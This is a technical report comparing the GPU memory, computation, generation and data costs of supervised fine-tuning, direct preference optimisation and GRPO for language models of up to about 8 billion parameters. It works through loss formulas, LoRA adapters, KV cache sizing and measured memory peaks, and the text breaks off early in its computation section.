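# What supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and group-relative policy optimisation cost for small language models

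## The three training methods and what a GPU must do for each

Small language models have up to about 8 billion parameters (or weights), the adjustable numbers that make up the model. They fit on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does the arithmetic, or on one server with several GPUs. Developers pretrain them on a very large body of text, then adapt them to a purpose such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems. They mostly use three methods to adapt them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

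A method's cost depends on four things: memory, computation, generation time and data. Memory is the GPU space needed to hold the model and everything else that training uses at the same time. Computation is the amount of arithmetic. Generation time is how long the model takes to produce new answers during training. Data is the example answers, preference pairs, or problems with known solutions that people, programs or other models must supply beforehand.

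### What pretraining leaves undone

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using two models far larger than the ones in this report. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pretraining, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then runs on into governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, responds as if answering a question. It names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

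Lambert divides the further training into three kinds. SFT teaches the model the question-and-answer format and basic instruction-following. Preference fine-tuning adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to state as rules, and DPO is one way to do it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on problems whose answers a program can check, and GRPO is the usual algorithm for it in open models.

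### Tokens, training steps and generation

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product is tiny for long answers, so training uses logarithms of the probabilities, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability is zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean more likely text.

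One small problem illustrates all three methods. *Pens come in packs of 12. Anna buys 7 packs and gives away 15 pens. How many does she have left?* The answer is 69. Suppose the written solution, "84 − 15 = 69", splits into five tokens, and the model gives them the invented probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.6. Their product is 0.205, and its natural logarithm is −1.58.

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, divides a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimisation step. The forward pass runs text through the model and produces the log-probabilities. The trainer uses these to compute a loss, a single number that is lower when the model does better. The backward pass computes the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The optimiser, usually the Adam algorithm, then adjusts every weight slightly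 to lower the loss. Adam also stores running averages of past gradients for every trained weight, and this optimiser state takes up memory throughout the run.

The text in a training step already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens in one forward pass. In generation, each new token depends on the tokens before it, so a 500-token answer takes roughly 500 successive passes. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, the attention keys and values, in a KV cache so that the model need not reprocess them. Even with the cache, the paper explains, the steps run one after another, and each involves so little arithmetic that most of the GPU's computing power sits idle while data arrives from memory.

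imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains the gap as a ratio, the number of operations the GPU performs for each byte it fetches. Processing a long stretch of known text reuses every fetched weight many times over. Producing one token for one answer hardly reuses it at all. Generating many answers side by side helps, since they share each fetched weight, though each answer still brings its own KV cache.

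### Supervised fine-tuning

For one prompt and one example answer, the SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The answer's $t$-th token is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. It is also called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that is now used for the other methods too. The trainer averages the loss over a batch of examples, and some versions also divide by $|y|$.

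For the pen problem the loss is 1.58. The tokens "84" and "69" contribute 0.69 and 0.51 of that because the model gave them the lowest probabilities, and they have the largest effect on the update. If training raised the probability of "84" from 0.5 to 0.8 and changed nothing else, the loss would fall to 1.11.

SFT, which has no single inventor, applies the pretraining loss to chosen prompts and answers. Ouyang and colleagues made it the first stage of InstructGPT, whose training recipe most early chatbots copied. It is the simplest of the three methods to run on a GPU, needing only one network and one forward and one backward pass over existing text. Its weakness is that the loss treats each token of the example as the only right one, so a correct answer in different words, such as "Anna has 69 pens", would get no credit. SFT also contains no examples of what to avoid, whereas preference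 methods, as Lambert notes, compare whole responses and include negative feedback.

### Direct preference optimisation

The InstructGPT recipe trained on human preferences in two further stages. First, people compared pairs of answers, and their choices were used to train a reward model, a network that scores any answer. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trained the policy to produce answers that score highly. This required training more than one large network and generating new answers throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method meant to reach the same goal without a separate reward model or PPO.

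Their argument starts from the objective that PPO was already pursuing: make the expected reward $r(x,y)$ high, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. This objective has a known best solution, in which the ideal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Turning that around expresses the reward through the policy:

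$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to estimate. It drops out, however. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired choices, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and both answers to a prompt share the same $Z(x)$. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

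$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$ compares the policy's probability for an answer with the reference model's. The preferred answer is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "lose"). The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

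In the pen problem, let the preferred answer be "84 − 15 = 69" and the rejected one "84 − 15 = 79", which contains a borrowing error. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the policy's probability for "69" has risen from 0.6 to 0.75, and its probability for "79" has fallen from 0.3 to 0.15. The four earlier tokens are the same in both answers and cancel. The two log-ratios are 0.223 and −0.693, their difference is 0.916, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss is 0.648. The update also shrinks. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair carries a larger weight when the policy ranks the two answers wrongly, and here the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.48. They found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

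For each pair, the GPU runs the policy forward and backward over both answers, and the reference model forward over the same two. DPO is an offline method, meaning it learns from a fixed dataset, so the GPU generates nothing during training. In the standard procedure, the starting model generates both answers beforehand and people then label them. A lab that downloads a public preference dataset skips this work, but risks training on answers that another model wrote. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues propose first running SFT on the preferred answers and using the result as the reference model, which adds a short training run.

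### Group-relative policy optimisation

The basic update in this family of reinforcement learning methods multiplies the direction in which the weights must move to make an answer more likely by a score for how good the answer was, as Lambert explains in his chapter *Reinforcement Learning*. The update makes the answer more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Most algorithms score the answer by its advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected.

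PPO gets its expectation from a critic, a second trained network that predicts the reward from each point in the answer. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, objected that the critic is typically about as large as the policy and so adds heavily to memory and computation. The critic is also hard to train well, because it must predict the reward at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, counts four networks in PPO. It trains the policy and the critic, and runs the reference model and the reward model without training them.

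GRPO drops the critic. For each prompt the policy generates a group of answers, and their average reward serves as the expectation. Each generated answer is a rollout, and the number of rollouts per prompt is the group size, $G$. The advantage of rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The rewards can come from a checker, a program that decides whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running unit tests on code. With $G = 4$, the pen problem might go like this:

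| Rollout | Generated answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 15 = 69 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 15 = 79 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 7 × 12 = 84, 84 + 15 = 99 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 7 × 12 = 74, 74 − 15 = 59 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Code that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, as PyTorch does by default, gives +1.5 and −0.5.) A success gets more weight when it is rare. If three of the four rollouts had been right, each would have received only +0.58 and the failure −1.73. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so the correct step "7 × 12 = 84" in rollouts 2 and 3 becomes less likely along with the mistake that follows it. These errors in assigning credit should tend to average out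 over many groups, which is one reason GRPO needs many rollouts.

If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that updates the policy only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The GPU still has to generate the groups that DAPO discards.

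The full objective, which training maximises on average over prompts, is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}, \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}$$

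Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $J_i$ averages the expression in braces over all the tokens in that rollout. The policy that generated the rollouts is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how far a token's probability has moved since then. The clip function keeps that ratio within a range around 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a common setting, raising the probability of a token in rollout 1 by more than 20 per cent does not increase the objective further. The last term penalises drift from the reference model. It uses $D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for that token. $D_{i,t}$ is zero when the two models agree on the token's probability and positive otherwise.

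Clipping matters only when the trainer makes several updates from the same rollouts. Shao and colleagues made only one, so every ratio was exactly 1 at the update. In the pen example, the four terms then add up to zero if the drift penalty is also zero. The weights still change, because the update depends on the slope of the objective, which is not zero.

GRPO is an online method, meaning it learns from answers that the current policy has just generated. Shao and colleagues tested whether it matters that the answers are new, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a simpler technique, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which is SFT on the model's own correct answers. Training on answers from the starting model worked about as well as the online version early on, but clearly worse later. They suggest this is because the policy at first resembles the model that generated the data, then diverges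 from it. This result supports generating new answers throughout training, despite the extra compute. They then applied GRPO to their 7-billion-parameter SFT model, with 64 rollouts per question, and its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

The original GRPO experiment took its rewards from a reward model, which contradicts the claim in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) that GRPO inherently requires tasks with verifiable answers. Wolfe explains that GRPO itself removes only the critic, and that using a checker instead of a reward model is a separate saving. Ghosh and colleagues warn, more convincingly, that without the critic's steadying effect GRPO can be more sensitive to settings such as group size, clipping and the scale of rewards. A lab may therefore have to pay for several trial runs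 to get a good one.

Current software also departs from the 2024 formula. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training library, sets $\beta$ to zero by default because later experiments found the drift penalty unnecessary. The trainer then does not load a reference model, according to Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*. Hugging Face has also stopped dividing each rollout's loss by its length, a step that reduced the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Experiments reported as "GRPO" may therefore have used different losses and kept different numbers of networks in memory.

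### LoRA adapters

All three methods can train either every weight in the model or a small addition to it. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is a small number called the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 0.8 per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. LoRA saves memory because frozen weights need no stored gradients or optimiser state, though they are still used in every forward pass. Switching the adapter off restores the starting model, so the same frozen weights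 can also serve as the reference model for DPO or GRPO. After training, a lab can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the result at the speed of an ordinary model.

### Where the four costs fall

Shao and colleagues also wrote the three methods in a common form, in which each update multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. In DPO it is positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one, and in GRPO it is essentially the advantage. The forward and backward passes through the policy are therefore the same kind of work in all three. The methods differ in cost because of the other networks each one runs, the number of answers it processes for each prompt, and who or what produces those answers.

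| | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab supplies for each prompt | One example answer | A preferred and a rejected answer | A known solution or another way to score answers |
| Answers generated during training | None | None | $G$ |
| Networks in training | Policy | Policy | Policy |
| Networks that only run | None | Reference model | Reference model if $\beta > 0$; reward model if there is no checker |

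For SFT and DPO, data can easily be the largest cost. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, estimated the training cost per example from their own run times and cloud rental rates. It ranged from 0.002 US cents for SFT on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.03 cents for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter one. Having a person write or label an example costs 50 cents to a dollar, and even a cheap machine-generated example, at about 0.1 cents, costs more than training on it. The training runs used LoRA adapters, and the estimate excludes engineering time and infrastructure.

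The price range does not cover GRPO, for which data costs less and generation costs more. For SFT, Shao and colleagues assembled 776,000 problems with worked solutions. For GRPO, they reused about 144,000 of the questions, and the policy generated the solutions. With 64 rollouts per question, one pass through that set requires generating about 9.2 million answers, each produced one token at a time.

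## Memory: counting what must fit on the GPU

A training run that needs more memory than the GPU has stops with an error, usually within the first few steps. Most of the memory requirement depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bytes the trainer stores for each. Small labs mostly use cards with 16, 24, 32 or 80 GB. A GB here is a billion bytes, but GPU software often reports GiB, which are 7 per cent larger.

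### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Most full fine-tuning uses mixed precision. The GPU does the forward and backward passes with 16-bit numbers, which are fast, while the optimiser updates a separate 32-bit copy of the weights. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a way of splitting training across GPUs, set out the resulting count, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it:

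| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 3 GB | 14 GB |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 3 GB | 14 GB |
| 32-bit weight | 4 | 6 GB | 28 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 12 GB | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 24 GB | 112 GB |

The 32-bit copy accumulates small weight updates that would be lost to rounding in 16 bits. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing, even if the update is repeated a thousand times.

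*ZeRO* notes that standard software could not train GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on a 32 GB GPU, even though its weights take only 3 GB. The total explains why, since training needs 24 GB before the GPU has processed any text.

Some software also needs 16 bytes per parameter, but divides them differently. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a manual for the library that also contains its GRPO trainer, gives 32 bits as the default precision for loading weights. Each parameter then takes 4 bytes for the weight, 4 for the gradient and 8 for Adam. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this method for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and gets 69.4 GiB, or four sets of numbers at 17.4 GiB each.

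With LoRA, only the adapter parameters need 16 bytes each, and the frozen weights need 2. Rank-16 adapters on every weight matrix in the layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 40 million parameters and take 0.65 GB. The total therefore falls from 112 GB to about 15 GB. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, it falls from 24 GB to 3.3 GB.

### Activations and output-layer scores

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, so the trainer keeps them until then. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) derives how many bytes they take in one layer:

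$$sbh\left(34 + 5\,\frac{as}{h}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the number of tokens in each sequence, $b$ the number of sequences processed together, $h$ the width of the model and $a$ the number of attention heads. The 34 is the sum of what the layer must keep for attention (11), the feed-forward block (19) and the two normalisation steps (4). The other term covers the attention scores between every pair of tokens, whose number grows with the square of the sequence length.

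Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, a width of 3,584 and 28 heads. Four sequences of 1,024 tokens need 30 GB for activations, while one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the same amount of text, needs 80 GB. Current attention software such as FlashAttention avoids storing the pairwise scores, which reduces both figures to 14 GB. The real number is somewhat higher because the formula describes an older design with a narrower feed-forward block.

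Gradient checkpointing removes most of this memory. The trainer keeps only the input to each layer, at $2sbh$ bytes, and recomputes the rest one layer at a time during the backward pass. In the same example, the stored inputs take 0.8 GB and the layer under recomputation adds at most 1.1 GB. Recomputation adds roughly the compute of a second forward pass. In *Rethinking Local Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), checkpointing cut peak memory from 68.7 to 33.0 GB and throughput by 18 per cent on Qwen3-4B, with two sequences of 2,048 tokens on each GPU. Hugging Face's trainers use checkpointing by default.

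Checkpointing does not help with the model's last step. At every token, the output layer produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary, so one copy of the scores takes

$$\text{tokens} \times \text{vocabulary size} \times \text{bytes per score}$$

The scores for 4,096 tokens take 2.5 GB with Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary of about 152,000 entries and 4 bytes per score, and computing the loss usually creates several copies. Measurements by Shi and colleagues give an idea of how many. With checkpointing on, going from four to eight sequences of 2,048 tokens raised peak memory on each GPU by 19.2 GB, or 2.3 MB per token. Stored layer inputs explain only about 0.2 MB of that. The rest is about 14 bytes per score, enough for one 16-bit copy and three 32-bit copies.

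This affects small models most, because their vocabularies can be about as large as those of bigger models. Qwen2.5-1.5B has almost the same vocabulary as the 7-billion-parameter version. At 14 bytes per score, a batch of 4,096 tokens needs nearly 9 GB for scores, three times what the model's 16-bit weights take. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* describes how to save memory by computing the scores and the loss for a few tokens at a time. On Qwen3-1.7B, this lowered peak memory use by about 30 per cent on one GPU, with little change in speed. The method is now the default for SFT, but it does not yet work with LoRA adapters.

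### Does DPO double the memory?

Under full fine-tuning, DPO needs an eighth more memory than SFT, rather than the doubling that is commonly claimed. DPO runs two models, but the frozen reference model has no gradients or optimiser state, so it adds 2 bytes per parameter to the policy's 16. The totals rise from 24 to 27 GB and from 112 to 126 GB. If the software loads the reference model in 32 bits, the increase is a quarter.

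The claim is nearly true for LoRA, where frozen weights take up almost all the memory. Loading a separate reference model increases a 7-billion-parameter run from 15 GB to 29 GB. This is unnecessary, since switching the adapter off gives the reference model. A published notebook for training Mistral 7B with DPO loaded the second model until a reader pointed out on GitHub that deleting it would give the same result with less memory.

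Full fine-tuning can also do without the reference model during training. The reference model and the dataset are fixed, so the reference log-probability of each answer never changes. The trainer can run the reference model over the whole dataset once, store two numbers per pair and remove the model from memory. For 60,000 pairs, those numbers take less than half a megabyte. The Hugging Face trainer offers this as an option. It requires no extra computation, and it saves some if training passes over the data more than once. It doesn't work with streamed datasets or with variants of DPO that update the reference model during training. GRPO cannot use this method because the policy generates the answers during training.

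The memory for activations and scores doubles because each prompt has two answers. A lab can offset this by processing half as many prompts at a time and adding up the gradients over several passes before each update.

### The inference engine and the KV cache

GRPO's update step stores the same 16 bytes per parameter as SFT, plus 2 for a reference model if the run uses a KL penalty. Generation adds to this. Training software is slow at producing text, so most labs hand the job to a separate inference engine, usually vLLM, which grew out of the PagedAttention work. The engine normally holds its own 16-bit copy of the weights, another 3 or 14 GB, and it needs room for the KV cache:

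$$\text{KV cache in bytes} = 2 \times L \times n_{\text{kv}} \times d \times p \times T$$

The 2 stands for keys and values, $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{kv}}$ the number of key-value heads, $d$ the count of numbers stored per head, $p$ the bytes per number and $T$ the total number of tokens in the cache across all answers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 4 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, every token takes 57,344 bytes. A group of 64 answers, each 4,096 tokens long, has 262,144 tokens and takes up 15 GB, about as much as the model's weights.

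The memory needed depends heavily on the model's architecture. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven attention heads share each key-value head. If each had its own, the same 64 answers would need 105 GB. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, is slightly larger but needs 34 GB because it has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 2 key-value heads and needs 7.5 GB.

Unlike the optimiser state, the cache can shrink to fit the available memory. If there is room for only 32 of the 64 answers, the engine starts with 32 and adds the others as those finish, which makes the run slower.

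vLLM reserves a fixed share of the GPU's memory when it starts. The default in Hugging Face's GRPO trainer is 30 per cent. On an 80 GB card that is 24 GB, which holds the 14 GB of weights of a 7-billion-parameter model and leaves 10 GB for the cache, enough for 42 answers of 4,096 tokens. On a 24 GB card it is 7 GB, too little for the weights alone, so the lab must raise the share and leave less memory for training.

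Full GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, with a KL penalty and all 64 answers in the cache, needs a total of 155 GB before activations (112 + 14 + 14 + 15). The 1.5-billion-parameter model needs about 38 GB.

### What dropping the critic saves

The critic in PPO has its own gradients and optimiser state, so it needs another 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The following totals are for networks that are all as large as the policy, and they exclude the inference engine, which both methods need.

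| Method | Bytes per parameter | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model and KL penalty | 36 | 54 GB | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model and KL penalty | 20 | 30 GB | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a checker and KL penalty | 18 | 27 GB | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a checker and no KL penalty | 16 | 24 GB | 112 GB |

Dropping the critic saves 16 of the 20 bytes that separate the top and bottom rows. Replacing the reward model with a checker saves 2, and so does removing the KL penalty. Dropping the critic is therefore the main memory saving in full fine-tuning, though training may suffer without it. Under LoRA the saving can be trivial, because the critic can be a second adapter on the same frozen weights, which would add less than 1 GB to a 7-billion-parameter run.

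### Taking turns on one GPU

Generation and training happen at different times, so they do not need memory simultaneously. Hugging Face's *No GPU left behind* (2025) describes an older arrangement in its software that kept them on separate GPUs. On a four-GPU machine, three GPUs were used for training and the fourth for generation with vLLM, and each side sat idle while the other worked. The newer arrangement runs both on every GPU in turn. In tests with varying batch sizes, it raised throughput by up to 1.43 times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.35 times for a 7-billion-parameter one, after an adjustment for the GPU that the older arrangement reserved for vLLM.

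Between turns, vLLM can free its GPU memory by entering sleep mode. The lighter setting moves the engine's weights to the computer's ordinary memory and clears the KV cache. The deeper setting discards both, which suits GRPO because the next update makes the old weights obsolete. Waking the engine takes some time because the weights have to return to the GPU.

The optimiser state and the 32-bit weights can also move to ordinary memory. Together they take up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, which leaves 6 GB on the GPU for the smaller model and 28 GB for the larger. The 7-billion-parameter model then needs 84 GB of ordinary memory, and every step has to move data between it and the GPU.

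LoRA can also save memory by letting the trainer and the engine share one copy of the frozen weights. Unsloth's *Memory Efficient RL* explains how its software does this. In its example, an 80 GB card is first split evenly between the engine, with 16 GB of weights and 24 GB of cache, and the trainer, with another 16 GB of weights and 24 GB for activations, gradients and optimiser state. Sharing the weights frees 16 GB. If the cache and the trainer's activations, gradients and optimiser state also use the same space at different times, 64 GB is available for each.

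### What fits on which card

The totals below assume 16 bytes per trained parameter, frozen weights in 16 bits, gradient checkpointing and sequences of 1,024 tokens. They allow 3 GB per answer in the update step for activations, scores and software overhead, which makes 6 GB for a DPO pair. The GRPO totals assume a checker, no KL penalty and room for 64 answers in the cache. "Tight" means the total exceeds 85 per cent of the card's memory.

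| Method | Model | Total | 16 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, full | 1.5B | 27 GB | no | no | yes | yes |
| SFT, full | 7B | 115 GB | no | no | no | no |
| SFT, LoRA | 1.5B | 6 GB | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SFT, LoRA | 7B | 18 GB | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DPO, full, reference loaded | 1.5B | 33 GB | no | no | no | yes |
| DPO, full, reference precomputed | 1.5B | 30 GB | no | no | tight | yes |
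| DPO, full, reference precomputed | 7B | 118 GB | no | no | no | no |
| DPO, LoRA | 1.5B | 9 GB | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DPO, LoRA | 7B | 21 GB | no | tight | yes | yes |
| GRPO, full | 1.5B | 32 GB | no | no | tight | yes |
| GRPO, full | 7B | 133 GB | no | no | no | no |
| GRPO, LoRA | 1.5B | 11 GB | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GRPO, LoRA, separate engine weights | 7B | 35 GB | no | no | no | yes |
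| GRPO, LoRA, shared weights | 7B | 21 GB | no | tight | yes | yes |

Memory use depends far more on whether a run trains adapters or every weight than on which of the three methods it uses. With LoRA, a 24 GB card is just about enough for any of them at 7 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning at that size does not fit on an 80 GB card unless the lab moves the optimiser state to CPU memory, stores fewer bytes per parameter or splits the model across several GPUs. Shi and colleagues divided the weights, gradients and optimiser state of Qwen2.5-7B among the eight 80 GB GPUs of one server, which reduced peak memory to 25.2 GB per GPU.

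### How the arithmetic compares with measured peaks

Without any splitting, Shi and colleagues measured a peak of 58.7 GB per GPU for full SFT on Qwen2.5-7B. The model has 7.6 billion parameters, so the 16-byte count predicts 122 GB, more than twice as much. The difference is likely due to precision. Their listed settings for GRPO give bfloat16 as the training precision, and if SFT also kept everything in 16 bits, including Adam's averages, each parameter would take 8 bytes, for a total of 56.7 GiB. The same count gives 59.8 GiB for Llama-3.1-8B, against measured peaks of 60.6 to 61.4 on most datasets, and 30.0 GiB for Qwen3-4B, against 31.5 to 33.0. The match is close if their GB are really GiB, as they often are in GPU software. So a model with 7 billion parameters can fit on one 80 GB card if the lab gives up the 32-bit copy that protects small updates.

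These peaks leave only about 2 GiB for activations and scores, although the scores for 4,096 tokens should need close to 9 GB. This is possible because the scores occupy memory at the start of the backward pass, before the trainer has computed most of the gradients, and are freed by the time the gradients are complete. On two GPUs with Qwen3-4B, increasing the batch from one 2,048-token sequence to two added only 1.5 GB. The scores set the peak only with longer batches. The table's totals for full fine-tuning are therefore a few GB too high for short texts.

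For LoRA the error can go the other way. Shi and colleagues measured 68.4 GB with adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, almost 10 GB more than with full fine-tuning. The adapter run was also 50% faster, which suggests that it did not use checkpointing. Even with adapters, the backward pass runs through the whole model and needs its activations. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) reports a peak of 15.6 GB for LoRA on Sabiá-7B, a Portuguese model, with the frozen weights compressed to 4 bits, which would barely fit on a 16 GB card. The weights would take about 3.5 GB of that, so most of the rest must be activations and overhead.

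Measured peaks for GRPO are harder to interpret because they include the engine's reserve, which is a setting rather than a requirement. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) therefore subtracts the reserve, which was 45 per cent of the memory on 80 GB cards. An update on four answers at a time took a further 1.4 GiB for 1.5-billion-parameter models and 1.6 to 10.4 GiB for models of 7 to 8 billion. The lower figures are too small to include a second copy of the weights, so those runs probably trained adapters on a shared copy. With the reserve added back, even the highest figure implies a peak of about 46 GiB on an 80 GB card.

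At 46 GiB, a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 7 GB per billion parameters. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a higher rule of thumb for LoRA-based reinforcement learning, 15 to 25 GB per billion, and says that models of 7 to 14 billion parameters typically need two to four 80 GB GPUs. The 7-billion-parameter model fits on one, though more would make the run faster.

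In tests by Shi and colleagues, the update step of full GRPO alone reached 75.4 GB on Qwen2.5-7B, even with 16-bit training and no reference model. That leaves less than 5 GB of an 80 GB card for the generation engine, whose weights take 15 GB, so generation must take turns with the update or run on other GPUs. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured smaller models on four 32 GiB GPUs, with the training state split among them and much of it offloaded to ordinary memory. Full GRPO peaked at 15.0 GiB per GPU for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 22.6 GiB for a 3-billion-parameter one. Adapters lowered those peaks to 10.1 and 18.8 GiB, a much smaller gain than the table suggests, because offloading had already saved most of the GPU memory that adapters would.

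Long sequences can account for most of the memory needed. For Qwen3.5-4B with a context of 128,000 tokens and no checkpointing, *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* calculates 453 GiB for full GRPO and 403 GiB with LoRA. Both totals include the same 384 GiB that depends on sequence length, which LoRA does not reduce.

Arithmetic also misses fragmentation, where free memory is split into pieces too small to use. *GRPO VRAM Requirements For the GPU Poor* (2025), a post from the company Oxen.ai, reproduces the error message from a GRPO run on a 16 GB laptop GPU. The run failed when it tried to allocate 1.9 GiB. The GPU had 1.28 GiB free, and the training software held another 2.41 GiB in reserved but unused memory. Together that was almost twice the amount requested, but no single piece was large enough.

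## Computation: counting the work per training example

Once a training run fits in memory, how long it takes depends on how much arithmetic it requires and how quickly the GPU can do it. The standard unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition. A rough estimate for each method needs only the model's parameter count, $N$, and the answer length in tokens, $L$.

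### Two operations per weight, or six

In a forward pass, the GPU multiplies each of the model's $N$ weights by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes about $2N$ operations per token. The backward pass takes about $4N$, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer, and each set takes as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training on one token therefore takes about $6N$ operations. These estimates come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

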